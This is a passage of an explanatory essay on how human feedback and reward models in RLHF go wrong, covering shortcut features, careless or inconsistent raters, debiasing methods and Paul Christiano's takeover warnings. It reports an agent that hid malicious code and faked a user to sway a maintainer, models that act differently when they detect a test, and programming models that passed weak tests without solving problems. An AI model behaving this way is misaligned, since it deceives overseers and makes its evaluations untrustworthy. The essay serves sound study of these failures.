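With β at 0.1, the best policy would multiply the odds of jargon by almost 6. It would multiply the odds of lists, which people had chosen 65.5 percent of the time, by about 600. The original preference may have had nothing to do with jargon. For example, experts may have written better answers and also used more technical terms. A reward model can't easily separate these explanations unless its training data includes pairs in which only the jargon differs.

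On the artificial pairs, where the other features stayed roughly constant, the five features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's choices (+0.36). In the copying case, the labelers themselves chose copied text, but here most people would agree with the designers, and the fault arises when the reward model generalizes from their choices. OpenAI's 2020 reward model exaggerated people's preference for length in a similar way. The shortcuts are visible in the text, and lists can help a reader, though vague answers don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested the reward models and judges on their own, so their figures don't measure how far a policy would exploit these preferences.

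*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria.

### How carefully people check

In 2019, OpenAI could only guess that labelers had chosen copied text to save effort. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of effort directly in a randomized experiment with 2,784 paid participants. Each participant checked ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to correct any figure they reported as wrong.

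Participants given extra work accepted more wrong figures. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the extra work very likely caused the difference. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were skeptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked automation, so the choice of whom to hire can also affect the labels. The task had right answers and did not involve ranking texts, so the study supports the 2019 explanation only indirectly. It does show that people check less when finding a fault takes more effort, and that paying for accuracy may not fix this.

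Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants each compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91 percent of these 200 swaps. One person chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

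The result suggests that asking labelers to justify their picks is a weak check, because they can give plausible reasons for choices they never made. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary. The page showed only one answer at a time and gave no hint of a swap, and a person may choose sensibly and forget the details a moment later.

In a separate simulation, Wu trained reward models on an existing dataset after swapping some of the winners and losers at random. With 10 percent swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably overlook. With half swapped, the labels no longer contained any information about quality, yet the smaller reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with length, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels. Careless labeling may therefore make the reward less accurate and also lead the reward model to rely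 on a simple feature like length, because the labels give it little to learn from.

Careless raters may also err in one direction, whereas random errors would mostly cancel out in a large group. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) analyzed two datasets of real ratings and found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 percent of the prompts. The remaining verdicts aren't necessarily right, since consistent raters can share a bias, but the verdicts do depend on which raters a developer excludes.

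Much less is known about how working conditions affect these choices. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suspect that stress changes what raters reward, but acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than preference ranking. They propose a test but have no results yet.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper and has since joined OpenAI's board, gave a much broader warning in November 2026. He spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, that the two described human feedback as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because training rewards a model for high scores, not for helping people. Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

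His main example was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid what it had done and created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable. The agent deceived a person during a task, whereas the 2019 policy only wrote more of what labelers had picked. The example shows that a model can manipulate someone who is checking its work, but it doesn't show that rater shortcuts in training caused the behavior.

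In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also observes that AI systems can detect a test and adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. GPT-2 copied whether or not anyone was evaluating it, so the researchers could find the copying just by reading its summaries. Reading samples is much less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

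### Would better graders be enough?

One can argue that these are faults in the grading, which developers can improve. Both sides of the dispute over the 2024 experiment supply evidence for this. Chandna and colleagues got a large gain in accuracy when they gave the reward model the story. Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead of imitated human approval. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

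Automatic checks have the same weakness as human ones if they cover too little. The automatic check used to train the programming models in the 2024 experiment ran only two easy tests, and the models learned to pass simple tests without solving the problem. Models have much less opportunity to do this when a program is rewarded only if it passes all 34 or so tests. Many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving personal advice, have no such tests.

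Developers can also try to remove known shortcuts from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was marked as the worse one. Disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, although some of what remained may reflect ordinary differences between people. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalize a reward model when its scores track any of several listed features, such as length or tone. This handles many shortcuts at once, but someone has to think of each one first. In 2019, the researchers would have listed copying only after they had seen it.

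*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for shortcuts while the reward model trains. A program rewrites the preferred answer with plainer formatting and less padding. If the reward model's preference changes a lot, that pair gets less weight in training. On the hard part of a standard benchmark, where style tends to favor the worse answer, this raised a small reward model's accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent, which is the level of random guessing. A model twice the size improved from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. These tests used existing data and no new raters.

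Hiring experts or checking raters more closely could improve the labels themselves, but preferences are hard to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest. If 70 percent of careful people would prefer the same answer, a careful rater agrees with a careful expert only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who guesses agrees 50 percent of the time. Telling them apart reliably would take well over 100 checked pairs. The paper therefore proposes testing whether raters repeat their own choices. If careful raters nearly always do, ten repeated pairs are enough, because a guesser would match all ten only about once in a thousand attempts.

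A consistency check would catch random guessing but not the 2019 shortcut, because a labeler who always picks the copied summary is perfectly consistent and would look like one of the most careful in the group.

In response to the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI gave more weight to problems that people notice but can't measure. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. Under that rule, OpenAI might have delayed the April update because of the testers' unease.

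Christiano partly agrees with the reply. According to the introduction to his interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and removing flawed rewards to help for the next few generations of models. He is doubtful about systems far more capable than the people who grade them, and he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping those systems under control.
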